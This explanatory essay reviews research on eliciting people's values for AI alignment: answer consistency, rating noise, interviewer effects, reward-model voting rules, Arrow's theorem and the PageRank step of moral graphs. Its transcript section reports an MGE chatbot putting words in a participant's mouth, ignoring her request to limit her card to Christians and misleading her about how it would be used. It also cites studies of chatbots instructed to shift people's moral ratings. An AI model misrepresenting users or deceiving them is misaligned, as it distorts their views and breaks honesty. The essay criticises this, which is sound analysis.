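Carelessness doesn't explain this well. The researchers threw out every session in which someone failed an attention check. In the larger study they also asked people to confirm each choice, and people went back less than 2% of the time. People also took longer to give answers that were unusual for them, whereas careless people tend to hurry. On one pair, the unusual answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the person's usual answer.

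The difficulty of a choice fits the changes in people's answers better. The researchers inferred difficulty rather than asking people about it. They estimated how much weight each person gave to facts such as years of life gained, used those weights to score each patient, and counted a small gap between the scores as a hard choice. In the larger study, people answered controversial pairs more consistently when the gap was bigger (a correlation of 0.43). The number of differences between the patients mattered much less. For example, almost nobody changed their answer on one pair that differed in all five listed respects.

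The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then had the models predict a choice for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, the models agreed this often on average:

| Models compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 79.6% |
| Different people | 73.4% |
| Simulated people who follow one fixed rule | 88.6% |

Two models of the same person, each fitted to one session from a different day, matched only six percentage points more often than models of different people. This gap understates how consistent people are, because the models of different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions and were therefore more accurate. Simulated people never changed their minds, yet two models of the same simulated person still differed 11.4% of the time. Fitting a model to so few answers could therefore account for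 more than half of the 20.4% disagreement between a real person's sessions.

### When the answer changes but the criteria don't

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Answers changed 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The link with difficulty held up even though they estimated people's weights only from pairs that weren't repeated, whereas the earlier estimates used all of a person's answers, including the ones that changed.

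They also compared changes in people's answers with changes in the models fitted to each session. For 55 people, the answers were less steady than the median but the models were more steady. These people seem to have kept weighing the same facts but decided close cases differently from session to session. Another 153 people were unsteady in both respects, and the importance they gave to different facts shifted between sessions. One kind of model, trained separately on each person's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the 147 people who were steady in both respects.

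The results from the 55 people are mildly encouraging for values interviews. Tom's card could stay the same while his votes went back and forth, but partly because the card leaves out how he weighs one consideration against another, which is what varies.

Even the steadiest people changed a little, relying more and more on the one fact that mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they thought or getting tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to collect people's reasoning as well. That is a good reason to interview people, though the choice blindness experiments suggest that people may invent the reasons they give.

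A change of mind partway through an elicitation can also cause problems. In the earlier simulations by Keswani and colleagues, the better of two question-choosing algorithms handled wavering on close calls well. But after a drastic change of values, in cases with many features, both algorithms did the same as or worse than choosing questions at random, because they still relied on outdated answers. The MGE chatbot also builds on Tom's first answers, so it could have the same problem if he changes his mind halfway through.

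### Are the ratings preferences at all?

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave almost unrelated answers. He concluded that they had no opinion and answered just to be cooperative. Political scientists call such answers "non-attitudes". *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the ratings AI developers collect are non-attitudes.

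The researchers examined two public datasets in which people give scores out of 100. In PRISM, people score AI replies, and in PluriHarms, they score how harmful a request to an AI is. The researchers looked for pairs of very similar items scored by the same person, and called the scores inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. The scores were inconsistent in 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

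The PRISM figure is not very reliable. A robustness check on a much larger pool of pairs gives about 55%. Of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent in the lower figure, only 65 involved identical replies. In the other 71, the replies differed, so giving them different scores wasn't inconsistent.

The researchers then narrowed these down to 44 cases with the same prompt, reply and model. They classified 25 as non-attitudes. For example, one person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

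These examples are convincing, but they can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The labels also depend on the researchers' sense of what a person could have a preference about. Someone might sincerely like a cheerful greeting the first time and be sick of it by the third.

The evidence on wording is more useful. PluriHarms contains three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent:

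| Subject of the two requests | Average harm scores | People whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank executives' education | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Large individual differences were about equally common for the app and the reactor. They cancelled out for the app, so its two averages were almost the same, but one wording of the reactor request scored 15 points higher on average than the other. If the requests really are equivalent, that gap shouldn't be there, and adding more raters would only make developers more certain of it. A single researcher decided that the requests were equivalent, and some of these decisions are debatable. For example, one of the education questions is about the degrees senior executives usually hold, while the other is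 about where the chief executive went to college.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that, for 18.6% of requests, leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether the request was harmful. The more consistent raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, so the researchers argue that inconsistency makes the overall results too lenient.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. For this analysis, the researchers measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied across different requests on one theme, such as privacy, adjusting for the person's general scoring habits. By this measure, a rater who distinguishes mild privacy requests from serious ones looks less consistent than one who gives them all 95. Leaving out raters who make such distinctions would raise the average but might make the verdicts worse. The researchers leave open whether filtering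 would produce a better reward model.

Finally, they ran a small survey of their own, in which 15 people scored two pairs of equivalent requests. The average shift between wordings was 17.7 points, and it was statistically significant for only one pair. Yet only about 13% of participants, or two people, moved by 15 points or more on either pair. These figures are hard to reconcile, because those two people would have had to move a very long way, or nearly everyone else would have had to move almost 15 points in the same direction. The survey adds little to the reactor result, and the researchers say they didn't design it as a controlled experiment.

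### Has anyone repeated a values interview?

Fixed questions are easy to repeat, and people don't always give the same answers. In the study by Park and colleagues, people gave the same answer to 79.5% of survey questions when asked again two weeks later. Boerstler and colleagues cite an experiment on whether to sacrifice some people to save others, in which 8% to 20% of participants reversed their verdict when asked again.

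Retests of values questionnaires often report the correlation between people's first and second answers instead of the percentage of answers that stayed the same, and the two measures aren't comparable. If everyone rated security one point lower the second time, the correlation for that rating would be perfect, even though nobody gave the same answer twice.

Figures on the test-retest reliability of laddering are hard to find. The breakfast and banana-farming studies compared question formats and methods of analysis, so they don't show whether a respondent would give the same ladder if asked again.

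We found no study that interviewed the same person about their values twice, though one may exist. Su and colleagues interviewed each person once, as did the MGE trial. The closest they came to a retest was the paired dilemmas, on which people took the same side about a third of the time. Their scoring was strict, since it counted some answers as mismatches only because the other version had no equivalent option. GPT-5 took the same side 60% of the time when it answered the same dilemmas with no information about anyone. If one model writes both of Tom's cards, some of the similarity between them may come from the model.

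The MGE trial's high endorsement figures don't show whether people would give the same answers again, because approving a card is different from producing the same one twice. Tom could approve a card in March about finding mentors and another in April about protecting the girl's independence, and mean it both times. The blind ratings in *AI and My Values* also measured whether people recognised themselves in an answer, which is easier than giving the same answer twice.

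Tom holds more than one value, and the interview records whichever one he happens to talk about, so a different card in April wouldn't prove that he had changed, either. A low repeat rate could mean that people's values are unstable, or just that one card is too small a sample of them.

### How to run the retest

Tom would do the interview twice, about four weeks apart. The second interviewer would be a different model without access to the first conversation, and it would ask for a different story so he couldn't retell the one about his sister. Researchers would keep the draft cards from before the software merges them, because merging can make two different drafts look the same. They would also remove the titles and have a third model rewrite all the cards in one style.

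Judges would then read pairs of cards about the same message and decide whether both cards record the same value, using MGE's merging rule. In half of the pairs, both cards would come from the same person, and in the other half they would come from two different people. The judges wouldn't know which was which. The pairs from different people would show how often cards match by chance, as popular ones such as "Informed Autonomy" sometimes will. If 60% of same-person pairs matched and 20% of different-person pairs did, the interview's repeatability would be halfway between chance and perfect. With 100 participants, the 60% figure would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The same people should also vote again on some pairs of replies, so that developers can compare the two methods.

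The researchers need to set a rule in advance for interpreting any difference between Tom's two cards. They could show him his first card among several strangers' cards and ask which he still agrees with. If he picks his own, he probably holds both values and hasn't changed. If he rejects it, they should ask what changed his mind and interview him a third time a few weeks later. The change counts as learning if he can name a specific cause, such as his friend's story, and the third card matches the second. It counts as instability if the third card matches the first or neither.

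This rule will misjudge some individuals, because a person who is wavering between two values has an even chance of repeating the newer one. It works better for a group. Suppose 40 people reject their first card, and in the third interview 30 repeat the second card while 10 return to the first. People who are wavering should split evenly, so if 10 went back, about 10 of the 30 were also wavering. That leaves about 20 people whose change lasted.

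The order of the interviewers has to be random, or a lasting change might only reflect a difference between the first interviewer and the later ones. A lasting change also isn't necessarily an improvement, since a persuasive chatbot could talk Tom into a value that he keeps repeating.

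## How the interviewer shapes the answer

A chatbot can change Tom's answer even if it isn't told to persuade him. It chooses which parts to repeat back, what to ask next and how to word the card. Klingefjord and colleagues published one complete interview from their trial, so readers can follow each of these choices.

### One interview, turn by turn

The participant is a Christian woman who chose the message from the girl considering an abortion. She began by saying that the girl should do what Jesus would want and not have the abortion, because the baby has a soul and feels pain and it would be murder. A language model rated this the most ideological opening among the replies to that message.

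The chatbot paraphrased her as valuing life as sacred and acting in line with religious teachings, then asked for a story about a decision based on those values. The paraphrase is fair but leaves out the baby's pain and the charge of murder. Instead of telling a story, she cited the commandment against killing. The chatbot then dropped the subject of abortion and asked about any difficult decision her faith had guided.

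She answered with a decision that her faith hadn't shaped. She had once thought she was pregnant and, although she was already a Christian, she would have had an abortion because she was in college and more concerned about herself. The chatbot told her that she had been torn between her situation and her faith, which she had not said. It then asked what she pays attention to when she looks back on that time, although MGE aims to record what people attend to when they choose, not when they remember.

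After she reported changing her mind about abortion, the chatbot replied that she seemed to value maturing and reflecting, then asked what feelings or thoughts stood out in moments of reflection. This clearly led her to answer that she notices how much has changed, because her faith has matured and she is no longer pro-choice.

She went along with this. She said that she thinks about how others would feel, that she had been scared and worried, and that she hadn't fully considered the outcome of her actions. The chatbot summarised this as how she makes decisions. It said she pays attention to her fear and worry, considers other people's feelings and reflects on the full outcome, even though she regretted not having done the last of these.

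When the chatbot asked whether these things opened up new possibilities, she said they would if she remembered to look to the Bible. She used the chatbot's phrase but corrected its account by making the rest depend on the Bible. The chatbot undid this correction by describing religious texts as something she consults "in addition". It asked whether consulting them made her more confident and more aligned with her values, and she said yes to both in almost the same words. The chatbot had instructions to check that her attentional policies weren't merely instrumental, but asking about confidence invited an instrumental reason, because feeling confident is a benefit of reading the Bible.

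The chatbot then showed her a card called "Religious Adherence", on which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. Its four attentional policies match what she had said only loosely:

| Policy on the card | Closest thing she had said |
|---|---|
| Situations where the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions | The Bible offers guidance in just about any circumstance |
| Feelings of loyalty and blessing when adhering to religious principles | Nothing; she mentioned neither loyalty nor blessing |
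| Actions that align with the user's religious beliefs | The girl should do what Jesus would want |
| Consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs | She hadn't fully considered the outcome of a possible abortion |

The card leaves out her fear, other people's feelings and abortion itself. It also covers every religion, whereas she had talked only about Christianity.

She noticed this immediately and approved the card only for Christian users, explaining that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot had just asked what changes she would suggest, but it didn't make this one. It told her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users" and that ChatGPT would respect the beliefs of people from other religions, which was what she objected to. She said no. The chatbot then asked whether the card was accurate for her own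 conversations with ChatGPT. She agreed, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value. The transcript contains no revised card.

### The promise about other users

MGE is meant to produce one alignment target for a model that everyone uses. In Klingefjord and colleagues' design, the model identifies the context of a conversation and follows the winning card for that context, whoever the user is. They mention separate, personalised models only as a fallback for conflicts that no shared value can resolve.

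So the chatbot misled her. She was worried about a Muslim asking for religious advice, and her card as worded covers that case, although a card applies only in some contexts and only if other participants judge it wiser than the alternatives. The winning card in that part of the moral graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which directs ChatGPT to consider the person's own relationship with their faith. As Klingefjord and colleagues describe it, that card isn't limited to Christians either.

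The chatbot could have told her that her card might affect replies to people of other faiths, and offered to limit it to Christian users. Other participants could then have judged the narrower card. Readers of the finished card would not know that she accepted it conditionally.

### In defence of the chatbot

The designers can reply that she could ask for changes to the card and refuse to approve it. She did both, but that control helped her very little here because the chatbot argued with her request instead of carrying it out.

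Probing is easier to defend. If the chatbot had accepted her first message, the record would have contained only a prohibition and an accusation. Instead it asked for a story, and she said that she had once been in much the same position as the girl, and had been scared and thinking mostly of herself. Someone with that experience might have very good advice for the girl. The transcript would support a better card than the one the chatbot wrote, about noticing whether the girl is too frightened to think beyond herself, whether she has considered the full outcome, and what the Bible offers someone in her position.

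It would also be unfair to judge the whole trial by one interview, which Klingefjord and colleagues chose as a hard case. They rightly present the card as a substantial reduction in ideology, but this isn't evidence that the card is accurate, because a chatbot can make a statement less ideological by removing what the person meant. They list model bias as a limitation of the stories that GPT-4 writes for a later stage of MGE, and the interview has the same weakness.

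### Human interviewers have effects too

People often want an interviewer to think well of them. Britain's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC, 2022) describes social desirability bias as an often unconscious wish to be seen positively, which leads people to hide unpopular opinions or behaviour. It adds that people may be more honest when they fill in a questionnaire alone.

The UK's Skills and Employment Survey asks workers about their jobs. In 2023 and 2024, interviewers questioned 2,824 people face to face, while 1,892 members of a survey panel answered the same questions, nearly all of them online. In *Skills and Employment Survey 2024*, Butt, Jessop and colleagues (2025) compared the two groups' answers to 167 questions on which they expected an interviewer to draw out more positive or socially desirable answers. If the method made no difference, the online answers should have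 been less positive or desirable on about half of these questions. After adjusting for differences in who took part, the researchers found that they were less so on 81%, and significantly less so on 63%.

The gaps were mostly modest. Across the 312 questions compared, the share of people giving a particular answer differed by an average of 3.5 percentage points. The researchers didn't assign people to a method at random, so some of the gap may come from differences between panel members and people who let an interviewer into their home. But these questions were about work, and people probably have more reason to worry about what an interviewer thinks when the subject is abortion.

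People may want to impress a human interviewer when the topic is sensitive, which is an argument for using a chatbot. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, suggests them for topics such as money and sexuality for this reason. The woman in the transcript might not have told another Christian that she would once have had an abortion.

But people still want to look good when the interviewer isn't human. *Mode effects on socially desirable responding in web surveys* finds that web surveys are generally less prone to socially desirable answers, but warns that these can return when people feel less private. Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, reports on a study in which AI interviewers changed how job candidates behaved and couldn't detect when candidates exaggerated. MGE participants have less at stake than job candidates,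 but unlike a web form, their chatbot praises them for their thoughtfulness.

### What AI interviewers do to answers

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 students to an AI or a human interviewer. Both interviewed through the same chat window, and the students knew which they had. The AI asked more than twice as many questions in about the same time, and students wrote roughly 65% more in response to it. Coders detected no difference in how specific the answers were, but a study this small could have missed a gap of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

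Only students talking to the AI skipped questions. Perhaps people find it easier to refuse a machine, which would be useful in an interview about abortion, or perhaps they were tired of so many questions. The study didn't measure whether either kind of interviewer led people towards particular answers.

A larger experiment came closer to measuring that. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025, published in a survey journal in 2026), Barari, Angbazo and colleagues asked 1,800 Americans about the country's most important problem, the economy, their news sources and their jobs. One group answered an ordinary survey. In the second, a chatbot sorted each open answer into a category and asked the person to confirm it. In the third, the chatbot asked for more detail or a more relevant answer.

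People gave more detailed and informative answers with the chatbots, but enjoyed the survey slightly less. The chatbot sorted answers moderately well, but it put slightly too many into categories where they didn't belong because people tended to agree with its suggestions. For example, someone who complained about rents might agree when the chatbot suggested "inflation" because it was close enough.

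The MGE chatbot asks for the same kind of confirmation when it shows someone a card. The error in the survey was slight, but respondents knew what their jobs were, and the survey's chatbot suggested one category at a time. Someone who has never put her values into words has less to check a suggestion against, and the MGE chatbot asks her to confirm a title, a summary and several policies at once. She may therefore agree too readily more often than the survey respondents did, though nobody has measured this.

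People also answer differently when they speak than when they type. *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) compared 252 interviews in which people spoke, typed or chose between the two. Those who spoke used more than three times as many words as those who typed, but coders found only 28% more themes in their answers. Participants reported being about equally willing to open up either way, although 55% would rather type, for comfort and privacy. MGE uses typing, which seems reasonable for abortion. Speech might produce fuller stories, but the chatbot could still summarise them badly.

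### When a chatbot tries to change someone's mind

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested deliberate persuasion. They asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had instructions to change the ratings, and others with a chatbot that kept the conversation away from morality. They rated the acts again straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later. On the nine-point scale, higher numbers mean more immoral:

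| Chatbot's instructions | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the rating stricter | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Make the rating more lenient | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Avoid morality | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The persuasive chatbot pushed low ratings up and high ratings down. Ratings could also move this way without persuasion, because extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them. The control average can't rule this out, since it mixes high and low ratings whose drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. If so, the lasting effect is striking, although the further movement after the conversation wasn't statistically significant. Ratings of how severely to punish people changed much less consistently.

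Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues interpret as a sign that people didn't notice the persuasion. This evidence is indirect, and asking participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds would have been a better test.

The study also doesn't show how much a neutral interviewer changes people's views, because its control conversations avoided morality. A third chatbot could have tested this by discussing the same acts and asking only what people noticed about them. If their ratings also moved by half a point, talking about morality would be enough to change people's judgements. If the ratings didn't move, the instruction to persuade would be what changed them in the original study, and interviewer influence would be less of a concern for MGE.

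A chatbot's advice can influence people even without a conversation. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants first read advice that ChatGPT had given someone else. When ChatGPT argued for sacrificing one person, 70% thought pushing the stranger was right, compared with 27% when it argued against. When it gave no reasons, the figures were 77% and 23%, not significantly different from those with reasons. The results were similar when the researchers attributed the advice to a moral adviser instead of ChatGPT.

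These gaps compare people who received opposite advice, so they don't show how far anyone moved from their own view. The analysis also included only the 1,269 people who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was, which may make advice look more influential than it is. Krügel and colleagues think people facing a dilemma welcome any way out.

This matters for interviews because a paraphrase also suggests an answer without arguing for it. When the MGE chatbot told the woman that she valued reflection, it gave her an easy answer to a hard question. She knew her own life far better than anyone knows a stranger on a bridge, so she should have been harder to influence. But two messages later she was using the chatbot's words, talking about new possibilities and the right path.

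### Would a model write the same few cards for everyone?

An interviewer can affect the result without pushing people in any particular direction. If a model conducting the interview draws on only a few values, it may fit many different people to them.

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons that people and language models gave for their judgements of 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit advice forum. They sorted the reasons into 60 values. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine of the top ten values were the same for both, but the models mentioned other values much less often than people did.

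Some of this gap is unsurprising, because about 40 different people commented on each dilemma, whereas the researchers asked the same models repeatedly. The models were also giving their own reasons. A model interviewing a person has that person's words to work from, which should widen the range of the cards as long as the model uses them.

In the transcript, the woman said several unusual things about fear, selfishness and changing her mind, but received a card that would suit almost any religious person. Models may also be biased towards certain values when they summarise other people, as they seemed to be towards Security in the Chinese interviews. "Informed Autonomy" may have come up so often in the MGE trial because it was what mattered to people, or because GPT-4 misread answers about something else as being about autonomy.

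To test whether models narrow the results, researchers could give the same transcripts to GPT-4, models from other companies and human writers, then count the distinct values each produced. If the human writers found 120 values and the models found 85, the models would probably be narrowing the results, provided the same judges decided which cards matched. When Russo and colleagues gave models profiles of the values people mention on each topic, the models' values became 13.1% more diverse, so prompting may help a little. But a model writing cards with a list of likely values might attribute them to people who don't hold them.

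### Safeguards

The simplest protection is to fix the main questions. Guven and colleagues did this, but let their AI write follow-ups and told it to avoid leading questions. Since tailored follow-ups have done little to improve predictions, MGE might lose very little by fixing more of its questions. After the story about college, for example, the chatbot could always ask what the person was paying attention to at the time. It should also have a fixed, truthful explanation of how the cards will be used. But an AI can still interview badly with fixed questions. On the first day of the student study, the AI repeated questions and in one interview wrote long passages about something else. The researchers had to discard all four of that day's AI interviews.

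Researchers can detect an interviewer's influence by assigning interviewers at random. Suppose one model interviews 100 people and another interviews a different 100, and 30% of the first group and 15% of the second produce cards about reflection. The 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the interviewer probably affects the answers. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) shows that such a comparison is practical, since it had five AI interviewers cover the same three topics, with 30 people for each combination. An MGE test should also include human interviewers, because models from different companies may all lead people in the same direction.

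Cards could also include verbatim quotations. Each attentional policy would need a supporting sentence from the participant, and the chatbot would have to remove any policy without one. Under this rule, it would have removed "Feelings of loyalty and blessing". The card should include the question as well as the answer, because people repeat an interviewer's phrases. Readers could then see that the woman mentioned new possibilities only after the chatbot had asked about them. This safeguard would be easy to add, but no experiment has yet shown that it makes cards more accurate.

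Researchers could test whether people approve a card because it fits them by first showing some of them a wrong card, with a policy that contradicts what they said. Suppose 30% approve the wrong card and 90% approve the real one. If the 30% would agree to anything, then out of every 100 people, 60 of the other 70, or about 86%, approved the real card because it fitted them. Many people might not object to the wrong card, as with Wu's swapped replies. Unnoticed swaps can also change what people later prefer, so researchers would have to tell participants about the wrong card straight afterwards and correct it with them.

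Finally, someone who had no part in the interview should review it. They would read the transcript without seeing the card, mark where the interviewer led or overrode the participant, and write their own card for comparison. Ideally, a human would review at least a sample, because a model may share the interviewer's blind spots. One reviewer isn't enough. In the student study, two coders gave exactly the same score for how specific an answer was only 53% of the time, and it may be just as hard to agree on whether a question is leading. Two reviewers would probably disagree about whether the chatbot's first paraphrase was fair, but they should easily agree that the woman asked for a card limited to Christians and didn't get one.

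## Combining many people's answers

A developer would still have to turn thousands of votes or values cards into one standard for the chatbot, even if every one of them were accurate. Developers combine pairwise ratings with arithmetic, whereas in MGE, participants judge which of other people's values are wiser.

### Pooling votes

Suppose 60% of people always prefer reply A to reply B, and the other 40% always prefer B. A then wins 60% of the pooled votes, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if everyone were unsure and picked A six times in ten.

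The reward model therefore can't distinguish a divided public from an undecided one, though a company might want to treat them very differently. An undecided public would probably accept either reply, but a divided one might be better served by a reply that starts with a question about what kind of help the girl wants.

Collecting votes from more people doesn't help if each person votes only once. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research showing that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly split one, but two comparisons each can be enough under fairly mild conditions. The simplest version is to ask everyone the same question twice. Everyone gives matching answers in the divided public, compared with only 52% of people in the undecided one.

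Companies often have several votes from each rater, but standard training ignores who cast them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They studied a dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness votes scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness votes and 25.1% for one trained on both.

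The researchers also trained a reward model that gives each reply a range of possible scores, which is wider when raters disagree more. When they judged replies by the bottom of the range, the rate fell to 13.4%, and accuracy at picking the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts was only two points lower than with the standard pooled model. Recording disagreement helped here, but the raters disagreed because they had different instructions, which is a simpler problem than people having different values.

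### The voting rule inside a reward model

Pooling also determines which reply wins when people disagree, by a rule that most developers never deliberately chose. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard reward learning ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes that votes are unlimited, that every pair of replies is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each reply any score.

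Training adjusts each reply's score until the model's predicted win rate for that reply, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the replies end up ranked by their actual average win rates.

Suppose Tom's example includes a third reply, which refuses to discuss abortion. Suppose also that 60% of people rank the church reply first, the clinic reply second and the refusal last. The other 40% rank the clinic reply first, the refusal second and the church reply last.

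| Reply | Against church | Against clinic | Against refusal | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Clinic | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The clinic reply wins, although most people prefer the church reply to both of the others. A reward model fitted to these votes would predict that the clinic reply beats the church reply 58% of the time, but the actual figure is 40%.

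This isn't obviously a bad result. Nobody ranks the clinic reply last, whereas 40% rank the church reply last, and a company with very mixed users might reasonably want the reply that fewest people hate. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over the strong support of a narrower majority, and note the standard complaint that it rewards blandness.

The influence of the refusal, which is nobody's first choice, is harder to defend. Without it, the church reply wins by 60% to 40%. With two refusals that differ only in wording, the clinic reply's average rises to 80%. AI models produce paraphrases easily, so the winner can depend on which replies the developer happened to sample. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies in a large group of similar replies, but somebody still has to decide how similar two replies must be to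 belong to the same group.

Borda also gives people a reason to lie. If the church reply's supporters say they prefer the refusal to the clinic reply, the clinic reply's score falls to 40% and the refusal's rises to 50%, so the church reply wins with 60%. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but a campaign group in a public consultation might do it.

Votes also don't show how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns from their votes to leave it out. This saves them a few seconds, but a poorer student who doesn't hear about the grant may lose her place. No method can always work out from comparisons alone which reply does the most good on average, however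 many votes it has.

Real reward models have a further problem, because they score all replies with one set of parameters and so can't score each reply independently. Building on earlier work, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that a reward model can then score B above A even when everyone prefers A. Training concentrates on the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences, so the model can get a small difference wrong even when everyone agrees on it. This can happen even with small neural networks of a fixed size. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that the simplest reward models do follow unanimous votes under idealised conditions, including comparisons spread evenly in every direction. The paper's examples of failure are constructed, so they show that the problem is possible but not how common it is.

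### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the collective ranking.
- Whether A ranks above B depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

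*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a reward model fitted to several people's comparisons is one such method. The Borda count violates the third condition, which is why adding a refusal reversed the order of the church and clinic replies.

The theorem means that a developer has to give something up when combining answers, but can choose what. It doesn't mean that every method is equally bad. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design training objectives that correspond to other voting rules, including one that counts how many head-to-head contests each reply wins. Some developers already use something close to that last rule without meaning to, because they keep only the majority verdict on each pair before training.

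Majority preferences can be circular, though. If a third of people rank three replies A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. One response, which Halpern and colleagues discuss, is to train the chatbot to give each reply a third of the time. That is fair to the voters, but it is rather odd for the advice a girl receives to depend on chance.

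Arrow's theorem applies only to rankings. Klingefjord and colleagues quote the economist Amartya Sen, who thought collecting more information was the way to avoid its result. They hope that the contexts of people's values and the relations between those values will be enough, but they don't try to prove it. If every participant ranked all the cards by wisdom, the theorem would apply to those rankings just as it does to preferences. The moral graph can still do better in practice, but only if people agree more about which values are wise than about which replies are good, or if specifying the context removes some disagreements.

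### How values fit together

MGE's designers don't want to pick the most popular value or average the values. They argue that averaging loses knowledge of where each value applies and stops moral learning, giving "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge".

Their alternative draws on two philosophers. Charles Taylor thinks people can improve their moral outlook without appealing to an ultimate principle. When a person changes their view and can say what mistake or omission the change corrected, Taylor calls this an "epistemic gain". Ruth Chang adds that two conflicting values may both fit within a third, "more comprehensive" value, such as one that shows when honesty matters more than tact.

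Drawing on these ideas, Klingefjord and colleagues define one value as wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. This may be because the wiser value clarifies what really mattered about the other one or balances it with something else.

On this definition, changing one's mind doesn't by itself make the new value wiser. Participants in the trial didn't agree that either "igniting curiosity" or "fostering a healthy family environment" was the wiser value for a parent. Someone who moves from the first to the second has decided that something else matters, which the designers call a shift in focus.

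Few participants would apply such a definition on their own, so MGE shows them stories. GPT-4 first groups cards that might be wiser or less wise versions of each other. For a pair of cards, it writes out what both are really about, what the second clarifies, and how each attentional policy on the first would change. It then writes a short first-person story.

Participants read three stories, chosen for their similarity to what they care about, and say whether each narrator became wiser (yes, no or not sure). In one example story, the narrator used to believe in discipline and forced themselves to stick to routines, but felt exhausted. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy reading, and the narrator concluded that curiosity is a better route to achievement.

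If a majority says yes, the moral graph gets an arrow from the first card to the second. The Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the trial describes a stricter rule, which also drops an arrow if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way or if the answers are too scattered. Only two of the 71 candidate arrows with enough votes failed because people disagreed about the direction.

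Each arrow must have received few votes. If all 500 participants judged three stories, they made 1,500 judgements. The final graph had 100 arrows, so each arrow received at most 15 judgements on average. If only 40% of the public thinks a change is wise, a random group of 15 would still produce a majority for it about 21% of the time. The stricter rule should prevent some of these mistakes, but a larger sample would prevent more.

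### Counting indirect support

MGE picks a winning card for each context using PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. A card scores highly if arrows lead to it from other cards that score highly.

Suppose there are four cards, with arrows from B to A, from C to A and from A to D. A reader starts at a random card. At each step she follows an arrow with 85% probability (the "damping" of 0.85) and otherwise jumps to a random card. No arrow leads out of D, so from there she always jumps to a random card. A card's score is the share of time she spends on it.

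B and C have no incoming arrows, so they get the same small score, x. A gets x plus 85% of the scores of B and C, or 2.7x. D gets x plus 85% of A's score, or about 3.3x. The four scores have to add up to one:

| Card | Arrows pointing to it | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.34 |
| B | 0 | 0.13 |
| C | 0 | 0.13 |
| D | 1 | 0.41 |

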